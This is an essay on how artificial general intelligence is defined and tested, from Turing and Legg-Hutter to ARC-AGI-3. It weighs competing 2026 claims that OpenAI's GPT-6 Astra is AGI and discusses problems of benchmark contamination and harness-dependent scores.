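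But a broader agent doesn't always get a higher total. An agent that scored 1, 0.3 and 0 would get 0.2875, slightly more than the broad agent, because the simplest environments are weighted so heavily.

The environments have to be weighted unequally, because there are infinitely many of them and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter justify their weighting by Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. In an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. We prefer 10 because its rule is simpler. Legg and Hutter's measure gives more weight to simple environments, so it rewards agents that prefer simpler rules.

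An environment can be extremely complex in this sense and still be easy, because it could give the maximum reward whatever the agent did. An intelligent choice can also turn out badly. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" If you say yes, you get the note. By the thirteenth note you have learned to say yes, but this time the man shoots you when you do. Someone who hadn't spotted the pattern might have survived. Legg and Hutter want to measure whether an agent chooses what is most likely to succeed, so they average its results over many environments.

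Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because K is not computable. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for something, you have to rule out all the shorter ones. You can't always do this, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop (the halting problem). Legg and Hutter call this the main drawback of their definition. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built a prototype test that estimates an agent's score by running it on a sample of randomly generated environments and averaging its rewards.

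The weights also depend on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be longer in another. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, and that this number is small for reasonable languages. But even a 10-bit difference can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024, so the choice of language might affect which of two agents counts as more intelligent.

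*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection seems fair. Simple hypotheses may be a sensible starting point when we know nothing, but it doesn't follow that an agent's performance in simple environments matters most. A hospital choosing a diagnostic system cares how well the system performs in the environments its patients create, even if those environments take long programs to describe.

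### Skill, and how fast a system acquires it

A machine that never learns could still score highly across many tasks. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes a system's score on a set of problems at time t, S(t), from how fast that score is rising, S′(t). A pocket calculator has a high score in arithmetic but never improves, while a child may start with a low score and improve every week. Wang thinks the rate is closer to what we mean by intelligence, and that "skill" or "expertise" is a better name for the score.

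Psychologists originally calculated IQ by dividing a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplying by 100, so an eight-year-old who solved problems typical of ten-year-olds had an IQ of 125. A single score gives some indication of how fast a person learns because people all start from roughly the same place. Computers don't, since a developer can load one with answers in advance, so Wang recommends testing a system several times as it gains experience.

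In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet made a similar idea more precise. He defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks" (quoted by Wang). This efficiency is relative to the system's priors (what it has at the start), its experience (how much practice it gets) and the generalisation difficulty (how far the new tasks differ from the ones it practised on). If two players reach the same level at chess, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million, the first has learned more efficiently. A program that contains a library of expert games gets part of its skill from its priors. Chollet argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data.

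Chollet designed a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, to go with the definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares, and a rule turns the left grid in each pair into the right one. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow, or to move each object until it touches a wall. The solver then gets a new left grid and has to draw the matching right grid exactly. The puzzles have different rules, so remembering the last answer doesn't help much, and Chollet kept some of them secret so that developers couldn't prepare for them. To limit the advantage of prior knowledge, he used only basic notions that young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

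ARC measures efficiency only indirectly, because its score is the percentage of puzzles solved and doesn't account for how many similar puzzles a system practised on or how much computing it used. Wang likes Chollet's definition but finds the puzzles too specialised, because they are all visual. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues worry that ARC has become another benchmark on which companies chase top scores for publicity. The designers have responded by writing harder puzzles. Subasioglu and Subasioglu note that when ARC-AGI-2 appeared in 2025, systems that had mastered the original scored only a few per cent on it at first. That is good evidence that practice on the old puzzles accounted for part of their earlier success, although the new puzzles' greater difficulty may also explain the drop.

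### Measuring machines against people

Chollet's puzzles are artificial, while people who worry about their jobs or invest in companies want to know whether machines can do real work. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed replacing Turing's game with an "employment test", which would measure progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. If machines could do 300 of 1,000 kinds of job, progress would be 30%.

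The weakness of Nilsson's test is that 1,000 separate programs, each able to do one job, could score 100% without any of them being general. Nilsson's answer was that researchers should build one system that could learn jobs as people do, through teaching and practice, rather than a special machine for each. If the same system does all the jobs, his test measures generality as well as automation.

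OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform people, which is a higher standard than acceptable performance, but the "most" in its phrase "most economically valuable work" could refer to kinds of task, hours of work or wages. If a machine outperforms people at 60% of all tasks, but those tasks earn only 30% of all wages, it is AGI when counted by tasks but not when counted by wages. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) reports the objection that this definition treats other work, such as unpaid care, as less valuable. The standard can also change over time. Offices once paid rooms full of people to do arithmetic, but that work stopped being worth much when machines did it cheaply.

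Companies that have to attract investors have good reason to measure economic value, but this can easily fail to measure intelligence. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Michael Bhaskar proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Subasioglu and Subasioglu cite reports that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as the point at which OpenAI's systems generate more than $100 billion in profit. That threshold can be checked against financial records, but a company could also reach it by selling enough advertising.

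Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a different approach in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They replaced the question of whether a system is AGI with two others, how well it performs and over how wide a range of tasks. The levels compare its performance with that of people:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
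| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

An expert-level translation system does at least as well as 90 out of 100 skilled translators. The comparison is with skilled translators because the typical adult can't translate Latin at all, so a system that could manage a single sentence would beat the median of the whole population. Each level has a narrow and a general version. Deep Blue reached the virtuoso level, but only at chess. To be a competent AGI, a system has to reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills.

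Morris and colleagues also said explicitly that the definition should concern "capabilities rather than processes", so a system doesn't have to be conscious or work like a brain. They chose this because researchers can observe what a system does but can't yet say much about how it does it, and they allowed that processes might enter the definition if that changes. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add a better reason in a footnote: whether a machine needs human-like processes to get human-like results is an empirical question, and a definition is a bad way to settle it. The same objection applies to writing "human" into the definition of AGI.

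They are less happy that Morris and colleagues left out physical tasks without explaining why. Physical tasks are no harder to test than mental ones. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested asking a machine to go into an average American home and make a cup of coffee. A test like this will matter to readers interested in robots for care homes but not to those interested in accountancy.

*Levels of AGI* also didn't come with a fixed list of tasks. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues supplied one in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), whose standard is a well-educated adult. They took it from a theory that psychologists use to organise human mental abilities, with general ability at the top, broad abilities below it and specific skills at the bottom. They chose ten domains:

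- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each domain contributes up to 10% to a total score, and a system that matches a well-educated adult in all of them gets 100%.

Equal weights are simple and reward breadth, but counting speed as much as reasoning is the researchers' choice, not an empirical finding. Adding up the domains also lets strength in one hide weakness in another. A system that was perfect in nine of the ten domains but couldn't store new memories would score 90%, even though an employer would have to brief it again every day. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total can mislead in this way, so they also publish a score for each domain.

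A less obvious problem is that psychologists designed such tests for people. The correlations behind the g factor let us infer something about a person's untested abilities from a few hours of testing. We can't assume that the same correlations hold for machines. A program might get full marks on the arithmetic questions but fail a task that any person with those marks would find easy. Testers can allow for this by using many more tasks than they would need for a person.

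### Which people, and are they general?

Any comparison between a machine and people needs to specify which people, since the same machine could match a median adult but fall short of an expert. Doctors similarly judge whether a child is short by comparing the child with others of the same age and sex. Morris et al. and Hendrycks et al. both name their comparison group, so readers know what the scores mean, even if the choice of group can be disputed.

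A harder objection is that humans are a poor model of general intelligence. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, imagines a company unveiling an AI that can't multiply 317 by 913 or remember your phone number. The company explains that the AI is human-level and most people can't do these things either. An ordinary computer can already do both, so a machine that matched people in every respect would in some ways be less capable than existing computers.

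Yampolskiy's argument that human-level AI isn't the same as AGI runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent is general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn.
2. Machines can learn some things that no human can, such as judging a person's age, sex and smoking habits from a photograph of the retina.
3. So humans are not general intelligences.

He takes another example from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut them and fitted a device that reconnected them in a random but fixed order. All the information would still arrive, but LeCun thinks you would never learn to see as well as you do now, even if the surgeon did it when you were a baby. The brain relies on signals from neighbouring points arriving close together. But a simple neural network that connects every input to every unit in its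 first layer would learn from pictures scrambled this way just as well as from ordinary ones.

LeCun concludes that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that we can speak only of rat-level, cat-level or human-level intelligence. Yampolskiy keeps the term but reserves it for a system that can learn anything learnable, which makes AGI the same as superintelligence. Humans therefore lack general intelligence by his definition, although they are the only things that could count as AGI under the identity definition.

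The reply is that "general" doesn't usually mean "without limit". A general store doesn't sell everything, and a general practitioner refers some patients to specialists. Nothing could be general without limit, according to a mathematical result called the No Free Lunch theorem. Averaged over every possible problem, with each weighted equally, all problem-solving methods do equally well, including guessing. But the problems we meet in our universe have a lot of structure, and a method can do much better than guessing on those.

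Chollet, whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, uses "generality" for the range of tasks within human experience, and "universality" for the wider range that anyone could practically tackle in our universe. He agrees that people are specialised. For example, they are fairly good at finding the shortest route through a set of points, but surprisingly bad at finding the longest. A standard based on human experience suits most questions about AGI, since the people asking want to know about work that humans do. It would be a bad test for an alien, or a robot with unfamiliar senses. Wang thinks that testing such a robot on human problems would be "totally pointless", however intelligent it was.

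### A machine that looks up its answers

All these tests use what a system does as evidence of its intelligence. Ned Block's look-up table is meant to show that behavior can never be enough evidence. Turing had touched on this problem when he imagined questioning a machine about a sonnet it had written, asking for instance whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". He thought that if the machine kept giving good answers, nobody could dismiss it as an "easy contrivance", meaning something like a recording that someone switches on at the right moments.

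In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block described a recording that could survive the questioning. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. In Block's example, programmers write out all of those in which one side's replies are sensible, and store them in a machine. When the judge types something, the machine searches for a stored conversation that starts in the same way and sends the next line. It would pass Turing's game every time, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because all the intelligence in the conversation would have come from the programmers.

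Nobody could build such a machine. Even a conversation with only 100 points at which it could continue in ten sensible ways would have 10¹⁰⁰ versions to store, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. So if a machine of ordinary size holds a good conversation about a subject the judge has just thought of, it must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. This is enough for a tester, who needs evidence that is reliable in practice, but it doesn't answer Block's philosophical point that intelligence can't *consist* in giving sensible answers if something unintelligent could conceivably give the same ones.

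Block's machine would count as intelligent under some of these definitions but not others. It would satisfy Morris and colleagues' rule about capabilities if it could match people on enough tasks. It would also count under Legg and Hutter's formula, which places no limits on an agent's inner workings. Chollet's definition excludes it because it starts with enormous knowledge and acquires no new skill. It also fails Wang's test of improvement over time. We can therefore agree with Block that the machine isn't intelligent and still define intelligence by something testable. The test has to take into account what a system started with and how it changes, but it doesn't have to require that the system have neurons or be human.

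Language models raise a milder form of the problem posed by Block's machine, because the text they learned from may have included a test's questions and answers. Subasioglu and Subasioglu argue that a test score always combines a system's capacity with its exposure to the material. We don't consider an adult unintelligent for knowing nothing about a subject she has never met, but a machine in the same position gets a low score, and one that has seen the questions gets a high one. They add that nobody can correct for this afterwards, because companies don't publish their training data. Keeping new questions secret, as Chollet did, prevents plain copying, but it doesn't completely separate capacity from exposure, since a system may have practised on very similar questions.

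### One definition or several?

Each of these definitions involves a choice of tasks. *The Relativity of AGI*, which presents a mathematical framework and was published in January 2026, makes that choice explicit. It argues that calling a system AGI has no definite meaning until we specify which tasks we mean, how often each comes up, how we score performance, and how much time, memory and other resources the system may use. Generality is then the system's average score on tasks drawn at those frequencies.

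The framework also includes a stricter measure than the average. Suppose there are 100 equally common tasks. One system scores 1 on 90 of them and 0 on the other ten, so its average is 0.9. Another scores 0.8 on every task. The highest score each system reaches on at least 95% of the tasks is 0 for the first and 0.8 for the second. Someone choosing an AI to run a power station would probably prefer the stricter measure.

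*The Relativity of AGI* proves that even a tiny change in the mixture of tasks can turn an AGI into something that isn't one. Suppose that AGI requires success on at least 99% of tasks, and a system fails only at tasks in Karakalpak. It qualifies if those make up 0.9% of the mixture but not if they make up 1.1%. Every pass mark has this effect, and we can avoid it by reporting the score instead of a verdict. The paper also proves that no program could decide correctly, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. Testing can still provide strong evidence, just as an hour of driving on a good selection of roads is strong evidence that a candidate will cope with other roads, even though it can't prove that they will cope with every one.

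If the framework is right, unqualified claims that AGI has been built or that it is impossible are undefined rather than false. A sceptic would have to say which tasks no machine could ever do well enough, how those tasks are scored and what resources are allowed.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that the choice of tasks is never purely technical. They compare intelligence with health and well-being, concepts that also both describe and evaluate people. Calling someone healthy describes their body and implies that it is as it should be. In the same way, a list of tasks for AGI reflects someone's view of which abilities are worth having. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, they recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals, each with its own justification, instead of looking for one definition to guide the whole field. They compare AGI with privacy and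 fairness, which people disagree about partly because they want different things.

Without a common standard, researchers can't compare this year's systems with last year's. But they can use other standards alongside it, and it doesn't have to settle what "intelligence" means. A translation agency needs a test of translation, while a regulator may want to test whether a system could break into computers without human help. A system could pass either of these tests and fail the other.

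## Does AGI exist already, and why do the answers differ?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes Brockman predicting that people would later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and saying that "it might be about this model". He was more definite about his own opinion, saying "I do think we're there". But in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he agreed that the meaning of AGI was still unsettled and praised Turing for replacing an undefined question with an operational definition.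 Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before the launch.

According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), Brockman was using the definition in OpenAI's charter, which the article gives as "systems generally smarter than humans". The charter instead requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A machine could be smarter than most people and still be too unreliable to do most jobs.

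Huang's definition is harder to guess. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang's post credited Astra with reaching AGI after training on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. These financial interests don't make him wrong, but they give readers a reason to ask for the missing definition. The post was his second such announcement of the year (TechSpot, 2026).

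Even the people behind the term "AGI" disagree about whether it exists. In April Semafor reported that Gubrud, the physicist who invented the term, had said AGI was already here. Goertzel, who helped to popularise it, tried Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, but faster. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that it still lacked a creative spark.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in a way that can at least be checked. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides that definition into two requirements, breadth and autonomy, and finds that Astra is closer to autonomy than earlier OpenAI models. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. But these figures compare Astra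 with an older model, not with human workers, so they can't show that it outperforms people at most paid work.

### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society's report, published on 10 September, notes that there is no generally accepted test for AGI, so it compares Astra against many of the tests and frameworks that researchers have proposed since 1950. Results from Astra itself are available for some of these, but for others the only evidence comes from earlier models.

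| Test | What the system has to do | Evidence about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation Game | Converse like a person | Results from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers can't account for by its design | Results from earlier GPT models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
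| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Do realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks by typing commands to a computer | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level questions, with tools | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Automate tasks that take several steps | 41.4% |

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, measured Astra's scores on that test independently. Most of the other scores come from OpenAI.

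The evidence from earlier models is weaker than it may look. The conversations in the Turing test that GPT-4.5 passed lasted only five minutes, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*. Astra is more capable than GPT-4.5, but it could still do worse on the test if OpenAI had trained it to admit to being a machine.

A different problem with the Lovelace Test is that its result depends on what counts as an explanation. Nobody can trace exactly why a network with billions of numbers wrote one poem and not another, so if the test requires that, perhaps almost any poem passes. But the network's designers can explain in general terms how it learned to write poems, and if that is enough, perhaps no poem passes.

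The AGI Society also considers tests that need a robot, such as Wozniak's coffee test. It discusses a list of ten tasks by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would count success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include learning almost any new video game within hours and writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Most people couldn't write such a book, so a machine could fail some of these tasks and still match a typical adult.

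Within days of Huang's post, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids. The result doesn't count as Astra's, because a more capable internal model produced the proof and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. The AGI Society therefore warns against crediting one system with the achievements of several. Nilsson's employment test has the same problem if separate programs do the jobs.

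The AGI Society concluded that the published evidence did not yet justify calling Astra AGI, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*. This conclusion leaves open the possibility that Astra would pass some of the tests nobody has given it.

It would help to have Astra's scores on a framework that covers many abilities. *A Definition of AGI* scores models across ten domains, where 100% means matching a well-educated adult, and gives GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. Both models are older than Astra, and adding 30 points for each new generation would only be a guess. GPT-5 did especially badly at storing long-term memories, so Astra's score would depend partly on whether that had improved. In March 2026 Google DeepMind proposed a similar framework, also with ten abilities, in a paper co-written by Shane Legg. Fortune (2026) reports that it covers attention and social cognition as well as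 reasoning and memory. The same system could score differently on the two frameworks.

### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 game-like environments, which people can also play. A player sees coloured shapes on a grid and gets no instructions. The player has to press buttons to find out what they do, work out the goal and then reach it. The score depends on both completing the games and how many actions the player uses compared with the number people need. When the test came out in spring 2026, the best AI models scored below 1%.

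The difference between Astra's scores comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses long conversations to fit in its memory.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores at six levels of reasoning. With the Standard harness, the scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the adapter, they never fell below 96.7%, even at the level labelled "none". This suggests that many of Astra's failures with the Standard harness came from losing track of what it had already worked out, since it could solve nearly every game when it kept its reasoning.

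The right score to use depends on what we want to compare. To compare Astra with other companies' models, we should use its 62.7% with the Standard harness, which ARC Prize can give every model. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% with that harness. Many reports instead compared the 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage did too.

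The higher score is arguably the better one for comparing Astra with people, since human players can remember their earlier moves. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. That seems too strict if AGI only has to match humans, because many people would also do badly if they could remember only what they had written down. On the other hand, *A Definition of AGI* warns that a system's strengths can hide a serious weakness, and the adapter may be making up for a poor memory.

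With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize based this comparison on about 500 members of the public, counting only those who completed each level. So Astra learned these games from less experience than people needed, which is close to what Chollet meant by intelligence. But it cost much more per game. ARC Prize estimates that it paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra's cheapest run cost more than $17,000, which would be over $120 per game even if it had covered all 135 games.

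ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the "ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", and the games cover only a few skills. The games have fixed goals and rules that never change by chance, unlike running a school or looking after a sick relative. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that the evidence for calling Astra AGI was still missing. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it.

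In April, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* offered the gap between people and machines as proof that AGI did not exist. Five months later, Astra had closed much of that gap, and ARC Prize said that this didn't prove AGI had arrived. This may look like moving the goalposts, but the two positions are consistent, just as blood groups can rule a man out as a child's father but can't prove that he is. ARC Prize had also said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. Still, anyone who treated the gap as evidence against AGI should treat its closing as some evidence in favour, and ARC Prize does call the result meaningful progress.

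### Is human-level intelligence already here?

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in *Nature* in February 2026, seven months before Astra, that human-level intelligence already existed. They based this on what language models can do across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Daily Nous quotes them as saying that we are "no longer alone in the space of general intelligence". The four work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego and, according to Johnson, had discussed the question for about a year.

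The philosopher Edward Feser replied that they had no serious definition of intelligence and no serious way to detect it. *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* quotes the central passage of his reply. Feser thinks their evidence amounts to another appeal to the Turing test, which can't distinguish real intelligence from a clever simulation. In his view, the test addresses what would lead us to judge that a machine is intelligent, when we should ask "what would make it the case that a machine actually is intelligent".

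Feser is right that these are different questions, since a patient can have every symptom of a disease without having the disease. But whether a perfect simulation falls short of the real thing depends on what is being simulated. An undetectable forgery of a banknote is still a forgery, because a real banknote has to come from the central bank. A device that always shows the right temperature is a real thermometer, whatever is inside it. Feser assumes that intelligence is more like being a banknote than being a thermometer, and Chen and colleagues assume the opposite.

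Each side would have to defend its assumption. Block's look-up table is a problem for Chen and colleagues if they think intelligence is nothing more than giving good answers, but not if they treat good answers as evidence of intelligence. Feser has to say what a machine lacks when it only simulates intelligence, and how we know that other people have it. We rely heavily on behaviour when we judge other people too, so he can't just say that behaviour doesn't prove intelligence.

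The two sides might disagree less if they had to stop using the word "intelligence". Feser's point about simulation gives no reason to expect machines to do worse than people at any task. It allows for a simulation good enough to fool the judge, which might also be good enough to satisfy an employer. So Feser could agree with Chen and colleagues about what present systems can do and still deny that those systems are intelligent.

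*Turing cycles* (2026) also objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that has picked up associations the first doesn't have. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or are asking whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. These readers could think the *Nature* article claims something that its evidence was never meant to support.

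### Flawed tests and leaked answers

In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith argued that many of the tests used as evidence for general intelligence don't work. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. A model has to fix a fault in an existing program, and automated tests check whether it has succeeded. The best models scored close to 80%.

In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting scores on this benchmark. Its researchers had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests rejected solutions that worked. The researchers also found that models from several companies could reproduce some official solutions from memory, presumably because the solutions had been in their training data.

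Landgrebe and Smith conclude that the benchmark overstated what models could do. Leaked solutions do raise scores, but tests that reject correct work lower them. The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that the auditors chose because a model struggled with them. The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of the full set, so if nobody could pass them honestly, even a perfect programmer would score only about 84%. The audit is a good reason to distrust the scores, but it doesn't show whether they were too high or too low, or by how much.

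Other evidence points more clearly to leaks. Researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could fill it in. Knowing the subject wouldn't normally tell you the exact wording of a wrong answer. Leading models at first scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark that used private code to prevent leaks, while comparable models scored over 70% on the older set. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new problems were also longer and harder, which explains some of the drop.

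They connect these cases with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Their example is Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. Some companies privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best result, which made their models seem better than they were.

New or hidden tasks can address this worry. Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests built from new, withheld material will show that machines can't cope with anything absent from their training data. ARC-AGI-3 partly tests that prediction. Astra earned both of its scores on semi-private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish, and it had to work out each game's rules while playing. Memorised answers wouldn't have raised the score from its predecessor's 7.8% to 62.7% with the same harness. Practice on the public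 games may have helped, since they share a format with the semi-private ones, but such practice is also a form of learning, as it is for people preparing for an exam.

Unsolved problems are an even better safeguard, because nobody can leak an answer that doesn't exist yet. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). If this proof or OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem survives checking, leaked answers can't explain the result, but we would still need to know how much the human mathematicians contributed.

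Games and mathematics are not much like the open-ended situations Landgrebe and Smith have in mind, where the rules change and there is no score. They may still be right that machines become unreliable in such situations, but by their own account, a bad test doesn't show that an ability is missing.

### The same future with different dates

The forecast date for AGI also depends on the definition. Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, has separate questions about "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system". The weaker standard requires one system that can hold a typed conversation like a person, do well in a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The stronger standard adds harder requirements, including a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. A newspaper might report meeting either standard as AGI, but someone who expects robots to improve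 slowly should forecast a later date for the stronger one.

A definition can also be demanding without mentioning robots. Suppose AGI had to do better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Requiring every occupation could delay its arrival by years, because a machine that outperformed nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers but not family therapists wouldn't qualify.

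Two people could therefore expect the same machines in the same years and still give different dates for AGI. TechSpot reports that Altman and Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, had predicted AGI by 2030, while Huang and Brockman think it is already here. Those dates alone don't show whether the four men disagree about what machines can do.

### Making AGI exist by definition

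AGI can never exist under the identity definition, but it already exists under a sufficiently loose one. *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* quotes the investment firm Sequoia, which announced in early 2026 that "AGI is the ability to figure things out". Sequoia admitted that this definition was imprecise and wouldn't settle any philosophical debates, but thought it captured what people want from a machine.

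Sequoia's definition doesn't say how many kinds of thing a system must figure out, so it leaves out the "general" in AGI. A car's navigation system has some ability to figure things out, since it can find the fastest route across a city it has never driven through. Sequoia clearly had something more impressive in mind, and described a program that did a recruiter's search in 31 minutes, trying different approaches when one failed.

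*Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* makes a similar objection, using the example of a straight line drawn through data points. The line predicts a value that wasn't in the data, so in a loose sense it has figured out something new, yet nobody would call it intelligent. That is a good objection to Sequoia's definition. But the article also argues that no program can be intelligent, because it is only code doing what people told it to do. This argument would apply to any program, whatever it achieved, so we learn as little from it about what machines can do as we do from the identity definition.

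*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, also claims that AGI is here. It places Astra in the first of four stages, "competent AGI". A system at this stage works effectively in a specific domain under close supervision, and can notice gaps in its knowledge but can't reliably fill them. Such a system might be useful, but "in a specific domain" is close to the opposite of "general". Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind also call one of their levels "competent", but theirs requires a system to match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. The phrase "competent AGI" therefore doesn't tell a reader which standard a system has met.

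Someone can define AGI carefully and still conclude that it arrived early. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI already existed. They separate how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but could attempt an open-ended range of tasks that nobody had trained them for. The claim that these models were general is empirical, and it could have turned out false if learning to predict words had produced only fluent sentences.

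Their definition still includes little about quality, so it doesn't show that a machine could have done a translator's job in 2023. The AI researcher Joscha Bach doesn't call the same models "general", because he thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the entire internet to learn what it knows. He and Agüera y Arcas seem to agree about how the models learned and disagree only about how much that should count.

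The same thing is now happening with "superintelligence". After Alpöge's announcement about the Riemann hypothesis, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, although El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* notes that he didn't say which model he meant. LeCun replied that we still don't have cars that can drive themselves everywhere, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. One reader answered that those teenagers had already had 17 years of training. Musk was judging machines by the hardest thing one had done, and LeCun by how quickly one could learn something ordinary. A machine could meet Musk's standard and fail LeCun's, so someone who wanted a driver would need to know which standard it had met.
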